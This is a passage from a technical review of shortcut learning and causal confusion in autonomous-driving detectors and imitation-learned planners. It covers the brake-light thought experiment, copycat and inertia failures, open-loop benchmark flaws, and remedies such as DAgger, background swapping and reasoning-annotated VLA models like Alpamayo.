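Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a second distance estimate, calculated from the known camera height and the point where the object meets the road. Its errors run in the opposite direction to those of the first estimate, so averaging the two cancels much of the error. The score rose from 7.2 to 27.3 with the higher camera and from 9.5 to 19.5 with the lower one. Both results are still far below the score of a detector trained at the right height.

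*GVDepth* (2024) also combines distance cues, but estimates how uncertain each one is. For a car whose contact with the road was hidden, the uncertainty of the position cue rose significantly. This lets the model give that cue less weight when it is least reliable.

### Moving objects into other scenes

Researchers can test whether a detector relies on an object's surroundings by putting the same object somewhere else. Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. In some positions a leading detector of the time missed it, and in one it classified the elephant as a chair. Other objects in the room also disappeared from the output or changed class.

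They then moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. In 20.6% of positions, the pasted object changed the detection of at least one original object, even under a loose matching rule. Much of this effect came from the pasted object covering original objects, and the figure fell to 4.5% when they counted only positions where it covered none of the original detections. Pasting also leaves unnaturally sharp edges, which could cause errors unrelated to context. The detectors date from 2018 and earlier.

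In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to blend unusual objects more smoothly into real street scenes. They tested open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt describes and were trained on much larger and more varied data than older detectors. In one set of 3,539 edited images, the detector Grounding DINO missed 26% of the objects with the prompt "object on the street" and 54% with "something on the street".

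The scene affected the number of misses more than the kind of object did. Mütze and colleagues made four versions of the dataset, with different objects in the same places, and ranked the scenes by the number of misses. The correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, so the same scenes tended to have the most misses whatever object was in them. When the researchers moved objects around within a scene, the misses clustered in certain parts of the road, even when every object was a robot.

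The clusters are good evidence of blind spots but don't identify the cue responsible. In the tests with random positions, every object had a box of 100 by 130 pixels, so distant objects looked far too big and near ones too small. The correlation with misses of the real objects was also weaker, between 0.44 and 0.61. However, editing an image doesn't necessarily cause misses. In *MObI* (2025), a detector that combines camera and lidar still found objects, with only small errors, after an image generator had removed and reinserted them. That study used a different editing method, but it is a useful comparison because it put objects back where they belonged.

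Real recordings would avoid the editing problem. *Context-based Motion Retrieval using Open Vocabulary Methods for Autonomous Driving* (2025) labels each person in driving data by the surface they are on, such as a road, crosswalk or pavement. A developer could use such labels to compare miss rates for people on and off crosswalks, matched for size, lighting and posture. This would test the crossing example directly, which none of the pasting experiments does. The labels would need checking, because some image-labelling models struggle to tell crosswalks from ordinary road, which is why the paper uses a different model for its surface labels.

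### Equal scores, different cues

Training data often don't determine which cue a model will use. Suppose that in every training image a human shape and white stripes are either both present (1) or both absent (0), and that a model's output is:

output = a × shape + (1 − a) × stripes

Any value of a between 0 and 1 then gives the same output on every training image, and on every test image from the same streets. For a person away from the stripes, the output is a. A model with a = 0.9 would detect this person and one with a = 0.1 would not, even though both would get the same test score.

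Abrecht and colleagues warn that two models can perform equally well by their loss functions and still have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious. This problem is called underspecification. Which model a developer gets can depend on details such as the network's design or the random numbers used to start its training.

Kumar and colleagues' experiment contains an example of correlation mistaken for cause. They averaged the two distance estimates, and also tried letting the network learn how to combine them.

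| Method of combining the estimates | Score at the trained height | Score with the camera 76 cm higher |
|---|---|---|
| Learned average | 56.5 | 9.5 |
| Simple average | 55.7 | 27.3 |

The training images all came from one camera height, so training did not favor a combination that would work at other heights. A developer who tested only at the trained height would choose the learned average, but its score would fall much further on a taller vehicle.

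### When surroundings help

Removing all context from perception would be a mistake. *Position* (2024) gives the example of a room, empty except for one chair, that could be a doctor's room, a classroom or a stage until the viewer sees a blackboard. Small and partly hidden pedestrians are also hard to identify without context. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) examined 148 pedestrians missed by a leading detector of its day and concluded that finding small ones requires also using the pixels around them.

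The crossing example shows that ignoring context can make a detector miss more pedestrians. A detector that could not tell whether a region was near a crossing would have to use the overall rate of pedestrians, about one region in 1,010. For the same visual pattern, it would then output a pedestrian probability of about 17% everywhere. At a 50% threshold, it would miss all 800 people near crossings and still miss the 800 elsewhere.

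A clear view of the person makes context matter much less. If seeing legs, torso and head were 100,000 times more likely with a pedestrian present than without one, the probability of a pedestrian would be 99.98% near a crossing and 98% elsewhere. Context has the most influence when the evidence is weak, for instance when a person is far away, in the dark or behind a parked car. The evidence usually improves as the car approaches, but by then the car has less room to stop. A clear view also helps only if the network has learned what a person looks like. If the crossing's stripes predicted people well enough during training, the network may have learned little about the people themselves.

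Whether a contextual cue is safe to use depends on when it stops working and whether the car can detect that. If the camera height is known, the car's software can correct for it, as Kumar and colleagues did, but the software usually can't detect that pedestrians have started crossing somewhere new.

### Breaking the link between object and background

One remedy is to put training objects in front of different backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small network to separate objects from backgrounds, using a few hundred images in which people have marked the patches containing the object. An image generator fills the hole each object leaves, and the method pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds to make new training images. The method assumes that the object alone determines the label and that software can cut it out cleanly.

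Training across several environments takes a different approach. It looks for invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment:

P(label | feature) is the same in every environment

If people in one city keep to the crossings and people in another cross anywhere, the link between crossing stripes and people is not invariant, and training can reduce its influence. Group DRO does this by minimising the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. CORAL makes the statistics of the network's features similar across environments. Both methods need labels for the groups or environments, and they can work only if the correlation fails somewhere in the data. If everybody in every recorded city keeps to the crossings, the link between stripes and people looks invariant, as a causal link would.

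Roder and Schweighofer compared these methods on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures with water or land in the background. In the training data, 5% of the birds have the "wrong" background. They also trained models without these birds, and made a synthetic set of pictures showing four vehicle types in urban, motorway, rural and off-road settings. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst combination of object and background.

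| Method | Birds, with exceptions | Birds, no exceptions | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 9.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| AutoBackSwap | Over 92% | 92.2% | 87.2% |

Group DRO helped when the training data contained some exceptions to the correlation. When there were none, both environment-based methods did worse than ordinary training, but AutoBackSwap still worked because it created its own exceptions. Generic changes to the images, such as blending them and altering colours, also made results worse, reducing the 33.4% to 15.9%.

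Large pretrained models did not reliably avoid the problem. On the bird images, CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, reached 31.5% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Qwen3-VL, a model that works with images and text, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background. On a similar test with dogs, CLIP often beat all the specially trained methods, perhaps because its training data included many dogs in varied places.

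These were all classification tests with one main object per picture. Driving is harder because a detector must also locate objects, and backgrounds carry information about distance. *A Simple Background Augmentation Method for Object Detection with Diffusion Model* (2024) puts a real stop sign against a purple sky, which may help a network learn what the sign looks like. But a pedestrian pasted too high on the road could teach the network to misjudge distance. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their method can place objects unrealistically. Developers using it for driving would need to keep each object's size and ground contact consistent with its new position.

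The remaining remedy is to add sensors that provide different cues. Abrecht and colleagues suggest that combining sensors may reduce brittleness, but they do not measure the effect. In the crossing example, suppose lidar also supplied evidence that was 200 times more likely if a pedestrian was present than if not. If its errors were independent of the camera's, the probability of a pedestrian away from crossings would rise from 9% to 95%.

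Lidar measures distance directly, so it doesn't need shadows or the horizon. But a model that classifies lidar data can still learn to identify things by their surroundings. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (2024) examined a model trained on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled lidar scans from around Karlsruhe in which most roads run past buildings, trees or pedestrian zones. The model recognised a road in the city centre, but beside a meadow it labelled the road more than five metres away as vegetation. If developers train the camera and lidar models on the same journeys, both may learn to recognise pedestrians only at crossings, and their errors will not be independent.

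## Correlation mistaken for cause in driving decisions

Causal confusion occurs when a driving policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's action but did not cause it. This kind of error is harder to find in a driving policy than in a detector, because the policy's own actions produce some of the cues it relies on. If a detector relies on a crossing's stripes to detect people, engineers can find the error in still images, provided they have images of people away from the stripes.

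### The light on the dashboard

The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

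A policy that makes this mistake can still agree with the driver almost all the time. Suppose a recording contains 10,000 images, taken ten times a second. The driver is braking in 1,000 of them, in 50 spells that last two seconds on average. In each image, the light shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong in the first image of each spell and in the first image after it. That makes 100 errors, so the policy agrees with the driver in 99% of images.

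The table follows this policy through one encounter with a pedestrian, first on the recording and then on the road.

| Image | Road | Driver | Light in the recording | Policy's output on the recording | Light when the policy drives | Policy's action when it drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Keeps going | Off | Keep going | Off | Keeps going |
| 2 | Pedestrian steps out | Brakes | Off | Keep going (wrong) | Off | Keeps going (wrong) |
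| 3 | Pedestrian ahead | Brakes | On | Brake | Off | Keeps going (wrong) |
| 4 | Pedestrian ahead | Brakes | On | Brake | Off | Keeps going (wrong) |

On the recording, the policy makes one error and then recovers, because the third image comes from a car whose driver did brake. On the road, nobody else is braking, so when the policy fails to brake, the light stays off and the policy fails to brake again. As a result, a policy with 99% agreement never starts braking.

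Held-out recordings don't reveal the error, because a human drove in those too. The light and the braking occur together as they did in the training data, so the policy would score about 99% again.

### Seeing a cue and setting it

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the dashboard example, the relevant arrows are:

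previous situation and action → brake light now

previous situation and action → pedestrian ahead now → braking now

The light is correlated with the braking but does not cause it. The past is a confounder because it affects both what the car's camera records and, through the pedestrian, what the driver does.

Statisticians distinguish the chance of an action A after *seeing* a cue X, written p(A given X), from its chance after someone *sets* the cue, written p(A given do(X)). In the invented recording, the driver brakes in 950 of the 1,000 images where the light is on, so p(brake given light on) is 95%. Suppose an engineer uses a separate switch to turn the light on at random moments. The driver ignores it and brakes as often as the road requires, so p(brake given do(light on)) is 10%.

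If Z stands for the past, the two quantities are:

p(A given X) = Σ p(A given X, Z) × p(Z given X)

p(A given do(X)) = Σ p(A given X, Z) × p(Z)

They differ only in the last term. In a recording, a lit light means the driver was braking a moment ago, so the sum covers only that kind of past. Setting the light by hand does not change the past, so the sum covers every kind of past in its usual proportion. The driver brakes in 95% of images that follow braking and in 0.56% of the others (50 of 9,000), so the probability of braking when the light is set by hand is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 0.56%, or 10%.

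Imitation learning estimates the first quantity. The second matters once the policy is driving, because its own choices then determine the light. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a policy can withstand such changes only if it relies solely on the true causes of the expert's actions.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments on two simple control tasks and three Atari games in which the policy's input included the previous action. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. With the number visible, the Pong policy predicted held-out actions more accurately but scored lower when it played.

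### More information, worse driving

The same pattern appears in a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite as strong evidence. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on 2.5 million images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The policies received a camera image and an overhead map of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. One version's map also showed the car's recent positions. The policies then drove in eight places not in the training data, and the game took over whenever the car got stuck.

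| Measure | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The prediction error, which the paper calls perplexity, is an average negative log-likelihood. In terms of probability, the policy predicted the expert's action better with history, and the typical probability it gave to that action rose from 37% to 43%. However, the car drove about half as far between interventions and collided about twice as often.

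The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison. If the distances are in metres, one intervention every 269 metres doesn't match 1.30 interventions per 100 metres. Collisions also varied a lot between runs. But the result was similar when Wang and colleagues drew the map with north always at the top. Adding history cut the prediction error from 0.969 to 0.853 and the distance between interventions from 235.85 to 96.70.

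Adding a road map instead of history also shortened the distance, from 268.95 to 218.94, but it slightly increased the prediction error. Extra input can therefore harm driving in other ways, so the more specific sign of causal confusion is that prediction improves while driving gets worse. Wang and colleagues themselves blamed imitation learning's tendency to fit the expert's data too closely.

### A stopped car stays stopped

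*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports a form of causal confusion that it names the inertia problem. The policy drove in the CARLA simulator and received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. In the training data, a stopped car, for instance at a red light, is nearly always still stopped a moment later. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had difficulty starting again.

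Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a camera records ten images a second. The driver presses the accelerator only in the last of the 300 images, so a policy that always keeps the car stopped is right in 299 of them, or 99.7%. On the road, a car following the same policy never leaves the junction.

Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before its time ran out. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. Most of the best overall results came from policies trained on only 10 hours. They attributed this to the variety of the data growing too slowly, because the extra recordings mostly repeated common behaviour.

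The result shows that adding more of the same recordings can strengthen a false link, but not that more data usually makes driving worse. All 100 hours came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road. Even at an average of 10 km/h, the recordings would cover the length of that road more than 300 times. Waymo's larger training runs, which used far more varied data, improved driving in simulation.

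### Repeating the last action

Inertia is a special case of the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat the expert's previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) expect this problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. Two successive camera images may be enough to work it out, since they show how the car is moving, so removing the speedometer reading does not necessarily solve the problem.

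*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the danger when a pedestrian crosses in front of a car. The expert brakes at once, but the copycat policy tends to repeat its previous action, so it brakes late or not at all.

The clearest measurements come from simulated robots. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. For a hopping robot, the network's mean squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on those of a policy that imitated the expert from two successive observations. The imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks. One walking robot kept its knee straight until it fell over.

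In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain when training favours a copycat. Let ε be the share of moments at which the expert's action changes in a way that earlier actions do not predict. To a first approximation, training prefers the copycat if:

error of the best driving policy on the recordings > ε

In the dashboard example, ε is 1%. Another policy might respond to the road and stop for every pedestrian, but start and end each spell of braking 0.2 seconds later than the driver did. It would disagree with the driver in two images at each of the 100 changes, an error of 2%. Training would favor the copycat because its error is lower, even though it never stops for pedestrians.

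Recording images more often makes the comparison even more misleading. At 20 images a second, the copycat still makes 100 errors, but among 20,000 images, so its error rate halves to 0.5% while the careful policy's stays at 2%.

### Planning with the cameras switched off

Many researchers have tested end-to-end driving models on nuScenes, the dataset from Boston and Singapore, usually with open-loop testing. This compares the model's planned path with a recording, so the model's actions don't affect what happens next. Two papers found that models could score well on this test with little or no use of the cameras.

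*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes AD-MLP, a small network with no camera or lidar input. Its 21 input numbers gave the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity, its acceleration and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its planned path over the next three seconds was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a model that used cameras as well as the car's motion. AD-MLP's paths collided slightly more often (0.19% of cases compared with 0.14%), but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

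The input contained part of the answer. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues derived the command from the car's later movement in the recording. If the car moved more than two metres to one side over the next three seconds, the command was to turn. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the recent positions also came from a human driver. They removed the recent positions but kept the command, and called the resulting model Ego-MLP. They also added a new measure, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road.

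| Model | Path error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP: own motion, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD: cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD: cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD without own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

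Ego-MLP matches the two camera models on the usual measures of path error and collisions, but leaves the road more often. It does well on those measures partly because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and its current motion is then a good guide to its path over the next three seconds.

The test with blank images is good evidence that VAD makes little use of its cameras. Its path error rose by only nine centimetres, although it could no longer detect anything. But collisions rose by more than half and crossings of the road edge by half, so Li and colleagues go too far in describing its planning as largely unaffected.

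They also gave VAD false speeds. Halving the speed raised the path error to 3.19 metres, which they regard as a sign that VAD depends too heavily on speed. This is weaker evidence, because a car's speed helps determine where it will be in three seconds, and even a good planner would make errors if given the wrong speed. Using speed is a mistake only when it replaces information about the road ahead.

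Closed-loop testing, where the model's actions change what happens next, has since exposed models that drive without using information about the road. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates real traffic in a simulator, AD-MLP had a success rate of 1%. It also had the largest path error in the benchmark's open-loop test, which compares the model's paths with recordings and has more varied driving than nuScenes. Open-loop tests can therefore also reveal the fault if the scenes are difficult enough.

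Bench2Drive is now the usual closed-loop test, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). It has 220 simulated routes, each built around a difficult situation. A model succeeds on a route only if it finishes without a violation (*ReAL-AD*, 2025). But a simulator can introduce new shortcuts. *Comfortably Stuck* cites evidence that models given a target point along the route learn to steer towards it, which can make a new network design look better than it is. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge for end-to-end driving.

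### The argument that feedback is to blame

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal explanation for most of these failures. They attribute them to distribution shift caused by feedback. The policy's output affects its next input, so a small error leads to situations that are rare in the recordings, where the policy makes further errors. In their example, a car brakes by mistake near a yellow light, and because the policy has learned to repeat its previous action, it keeps braking.

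Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε on the expert's own recordings and then drives for T steps. If errors do not lead to further errors, the expected number is Tε. In the worst case, one error spoils all the steps that follow, and the limit grows to T²ε. For one minute of driving at ten decisions a second and an error rate of 0.1%:

Tε = 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 errors

T²ε = 600² × 0.001 = 360 errors

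Spencer and colleagues also dispute the causal graph, arguing that a confounder need not mislead a model if it is in the data. De Haan's confounder, the previous situation and action, was fully recorded. If the recordings are unlimited and include every relevant situation, a sufficiently flexible model will recover the expert's policy. In the dashboard example, a model that follows the light agrees with the expert on 99% of the data, but it can reach 100% only by using the pedestrian. On this view, the model has failed to learn the remaining 1% of the data, which contains every decision to brake.

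Spencer and colleagues found that plain imitation came close to the expert in most of seven standard control tasks. In the hopping robot task, for example, it scored 3,258 and the expert scored 3,554. They also report reasonable results after repeating some of de Haan and colleagues' experiments with better optimisation and different networks. These results weaken the case that those experiments required a causal remedy. They are much weaker evidence about cars, because Spencer and colleagues consider the standard tasks so easy that they don't reproduce the problems of real driving.

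The two groups disagree about whether more data should fix the fault when the input contains everything the expert used. Spencer and colleagues predict that enough varied data and a flexible model will fix it, even with the brake light left in the image. De Haan and colleagues expect the policy to need help in identifying the true causes. The results from de Haan and colleagues fall between these positions. With the previous action in the input, some policies eventually caught up as demonstrations increased, while others failed completely.

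Codevilla and colleagues' finding that inertia grew with more data is not a fair test of Spencer's theory, although it seems to contradict it. The recordings came from one small town, and a single image does not show how other vehicles are moving, so the data lacked the variety and information that the theory requires.

A second difference concerns changes that the policy did not cause. If the brake light's wiring fails and the light stays on, a policy that relies only on the road will be unaffected. A policy trained to cope with the consequences of its own actions may never have been trained on a clear road with the light on, so correcting for feedback alone does not guarantee that it will keep driving.

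Both sides agree that hidden causes are a problem. Suppose a driver brakes after glimpsing a child through the windows of a parked car, but the camera's image is too coarse to show the child. The brake light may then be the best available predictor of braking, and more recordings like this one will not change that. Copying can also be the best solution for other reasons. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a design in which part of the required output can be copied exactly from the input, so more data cannot remove the shortcut.

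Spencer's account better explains how a small error becomes a crash, and probably the failures in simple games too. De Haan's is more useful for deciding which inputs are dangerous. Real driving data have gaps and leave out some of the driver's reasons, so neither account gives reason to expect that collecting more of the same recordings will remove the fault.

### The first remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the policy gets into. The DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm does this in a loop. The policy drives, the expert labels each situation with the correct action, and developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy. In the dashboard example, the policy approaches a pedestrian with the light off, and the expert's label is "brake". After many such examples, following the light no longer gives a low error.

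DAgger works whichever explanation of the problem is correct, and in theory it reduces the worst case from T²ε to a multiple of Tε. But the expert must answer many queries. In Wen and colleagues' walking task, plain imitation with history scored 592 and the expert scored 2,428. DAgger reached 701 after 100 queries and 2,170 after 1,000. On a real road, someone would also have to let a faulty policy approach pedestrians, and a human who is not controlling the car finds it hard to say exactly how much to steer or brake at each moment.

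De Haan and colleagues tried to use fewer queries by searching for the true causes. With n input variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or more than a billion for 30 variables. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then estimated which inputs to keep, either by letting versions with different inputs hidden play the game or by asking an expert about the situations where those versions disagreed most. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number.

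This method needed tens of trials on the hill-climbing and hopping tasks. To match its results, DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries for hill-climbing and tens of thousands for hopping. But the method works well only if software can first separate an image into meaningful variables. In Wen and colleagues' walking task, it scored 474, worse than plain imitation. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid expert queries by changing the state in which the system starts. They demonstrated this on a balancing pole and a simple robot arm, which are also very different from driving.

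Developers can instead remove the suspicious input. Dropping history helped in the *Grand Theft Auto* experiment, but a policy given only a single image cannot measure the speed of the car in front. In one of Wen and colleagues' running tasks, dropping history reduced the score from 820 to −38. As a compromise, developers can hide the input only some of the time during training. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that two later planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, are trained this way to reduce their dependence on the vehicle ahead or on the car's own motion.

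Another approach keeps the input but makes copying earlier actions produce a larger training error. Wen and colleagues' 2021 method first trains a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone. It then trains the driving policy with more weight on the moments that network gets wrong, such as a traffic light turning green. In the dashboard example, giving each of the 100 changes a weight of 100 would raise the copycat's error from 1% to about 50%. Spencer and colleagues propose a related correction that uses a simulator to find which situations the policy reaches, then gives more weight to similar situations in the recorded data. Neither method can give weight to a situation that the expert never met.

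Chuang and colleagues use a separate part of the network to process the history and train it to predict the *change* in action. Repeating the previous action corresponds to a change of zero, so storing the action itself helps little with this prediction. The rest of the policy combines the output of this part with the current image.

Codevilla and colleagues addressed inertia by training the image-processing part of their network to also predict the car's speed. That part is then more likely to pick up visual cues such as free road or the colour of a traffic light, and the policy depends less on the speedometer. The table gives the percentage of simulated journeys that the car completed without a serious collision.

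| Traffic | Familiar town, without speed prediction | Familiar town, with it | New town and weather, without it | New town and weather, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The gains are consistent, but their exact sizes are uncertain because success rates varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. Some cars still failed to restart. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) later tried to remove inertia by learning the causes explicitly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* concludes that each form of causal confusion has so far needed either its own remedy or expensive expert queries, and that nobody has shown that a remedy for one form works on another.

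## Whether causal training and reasoning models correct the error

The remedies in the previous section mostly target one misleading input at a time. Researchers have since tried to correct causal confusion more generally, either by using the theory of confounding in training or by having a model generate a written reason before it plans a path. Both approaches have raised driving scores, but scores can rise for many reasons, so some researchers have also tested directly whether a model brakes because of an obstacle.

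### Comparing like with like

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from VAD, the planner that scored well on nuScenes even with blank images. In their example of the fault they want to remove, other cars in the recordings brake mostly at junctions, so a model may learn to slow down at every junction and react late to a braking car elsewhere.

The standard statistical correction is to calculate p(A given do(X)) as described earlier. With the kind of place as Z, this compares junctions only with other junctions. The calculation requires a list of situations, which driving recordings do not supply. Tang and colleagues therefore ran a trained VAD over the training data and grouped its internal representations into 19 clusters: ten for objects, three for parts of the map and six for the movements of other road users. Components added to the network then use the clusters to estimate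 the part of a representation that merely reflects its usual context, and remove it.

The adjustment works only if the list includes the confounder. None of the 19 clusters describes the car's own motion, which may be why CausalVAD still depends heavily on speed. When Tang and colleagues set the speed input to zero, CausalVAD's path error rose about ninefold, from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. The error of VAD-Tiny, the small version of VAD that they used for comparison, rose by a similar factor, from 0.74 to 6.94 metres.

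### Lane centrelines as training targets

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute the error to the human paths that models learn to imitate. A driver may drift from the middle of the lane because of habit or slightly imprecise steering, and a model trained to reproduce the drift can learn to associate it with something in the scene that did not cause it. Their method replaces points on the human path with nearby points on the lane's centreline. It also trains the model to choose a lane, and penalises planned paths that overlap the predicted positions of other road users.

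Both methods improved results on Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes.

| Model | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-Tiny, as retrained by Tang and colleagues | 42.73 | 14.18% |
| CausalVAD | 49.83 | 19.42% |
| VAD-Base | 42.35 | 15.00% |
| Perception-guided training | 78.08 | 48.64% |

CausalVAD's gain is about 12 routes, only slightly more than the difference between the two papers' success rates for VAD-Tiny. Huang and colleagues list that rate as 10.45%. The model trained with perception guidance completed 107 routes, compared with 33 for VAD-Base, but its comfort score fell from 46.01 to 12.37.

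Huang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time and measured success in merging and overtaking.

| Training | Path error against the human driver | Average success in merging and overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 m | 14.89% |
| With centreline targets | 0.78 m | 25.35% |
| With lane choice as well | 0.75 m | 34.10% |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.77 m | 54.17% |
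| All three parts, without the imitation loss | 2.89 m | 33.40% |

The model in the last row strayed more than three times as far from the human path as the imitator did, but it succeeded more than twice as often. This is another sign that how closely a model follows the human path is a poor measure of its driving skill.

The results do not establish that the model learned causes. The overlap penalty contributed the largest gain, and it teaches the model that some paths end in a collision, which recordings of careful drivers rarely show. A model could benefit from that lesson and still rely on a misleading cue. The method also depends on perception, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the penalty cannot teach the model to avoid an object that perception misses.

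### Writing the reason before the path

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action (VLA) research models from NVIDIA. The models take in images and text and produce text and a planned path. They learn from recordings to which annotators have added a reason for the driver's action.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the annotations, called Chain of Causation. Earlier datasets contained vague advice to be cautious, or irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather. Some annotators had also watched the whole video and cited events that happened after the driver acted. For Alpamayo, annotators work in a fixed order:

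1. They select a clip in which the driver makes a clear decision, and usually mark a moment half a second before the car's behaviour changes.
2. They list possible causes using only the two seconds before that moment.
3. They watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lane.
4. They write a short explanation that links the decision to the causes already listed.

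The dataset has 700,000 video segments. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations, and people checked or wrote roughly a tenth. The procedure stops an explanation from citing future events, but the stated cause is still an annotator's inference, because nobody asked the driver for the actual reason.

When driving, Alpamayo processes the images and the car's recent motion, writes its reasoning and then produces a path. The path can depend on both the inputs and the reasoning, but the design doesn't require it to depend on the reasoning. The inputs still include the motion history that misled earlier planners.

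In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version trained on the same recordings without the explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene. The distance driven between close encounters that were the car's own fault was nearly the same for both versions, at 0.86 and 0.87 km. The explanations therefore seem to have helped the car stay on the road, but there is little evidence that they helped it avoid other road users.

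The developers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the reward its outputs receive. Rewarding only the quality of explanations raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered the rate at which explanation and path agreed from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised that rate to 0.85. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the explanation guides the path, since a model could plan the path from the car's speed and write an explanation that fits.

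NVIDIA reports a further gain for the newer Alpamayo 2 Super. It scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in closed-loop simulation, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, but the ranges overlap. The new model still receives the car's motion history.

### The same road with and without an obstacle

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested whether Alpamayo 1.5 responds to an obstacle in its lane. One of the researchers works at NVIDIA. In the CARLA simulator, they placed a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead of the car, then removed it and kept everything else the same, including the site and the car's motion. The obstacle therefore caused any difference between the model's plans with and without it.

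The model produced six possible paths for each scene, and 58.1% of these paths took the car into the space the obstacle occupied. At six new sites, the figure was 65.0%. Some of these intrusions were unavoidable, because a car only eight metres from a truck may have no room to stop.

The model's internal representation of the images contained information about the obstacle. Cercola and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect obstacles from that representation, and it reached an AUC of 0.998, meaning that, given one scene with an obstacle and one without, it would score the scene with the obstacle higher 99.8% of the time. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, planned paths still entered the obstacle's space. At eight metres, most of the paths braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

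A mistaken plan at one moment might not matter if the model corrected it as the car approached the obstacle. The researchers therefore ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. They put a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car in 24 scenes and let the model replan repeatedly. Front collisions rose from about a quarter of runs to about four-fifths. At the critical moments, gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop the car.

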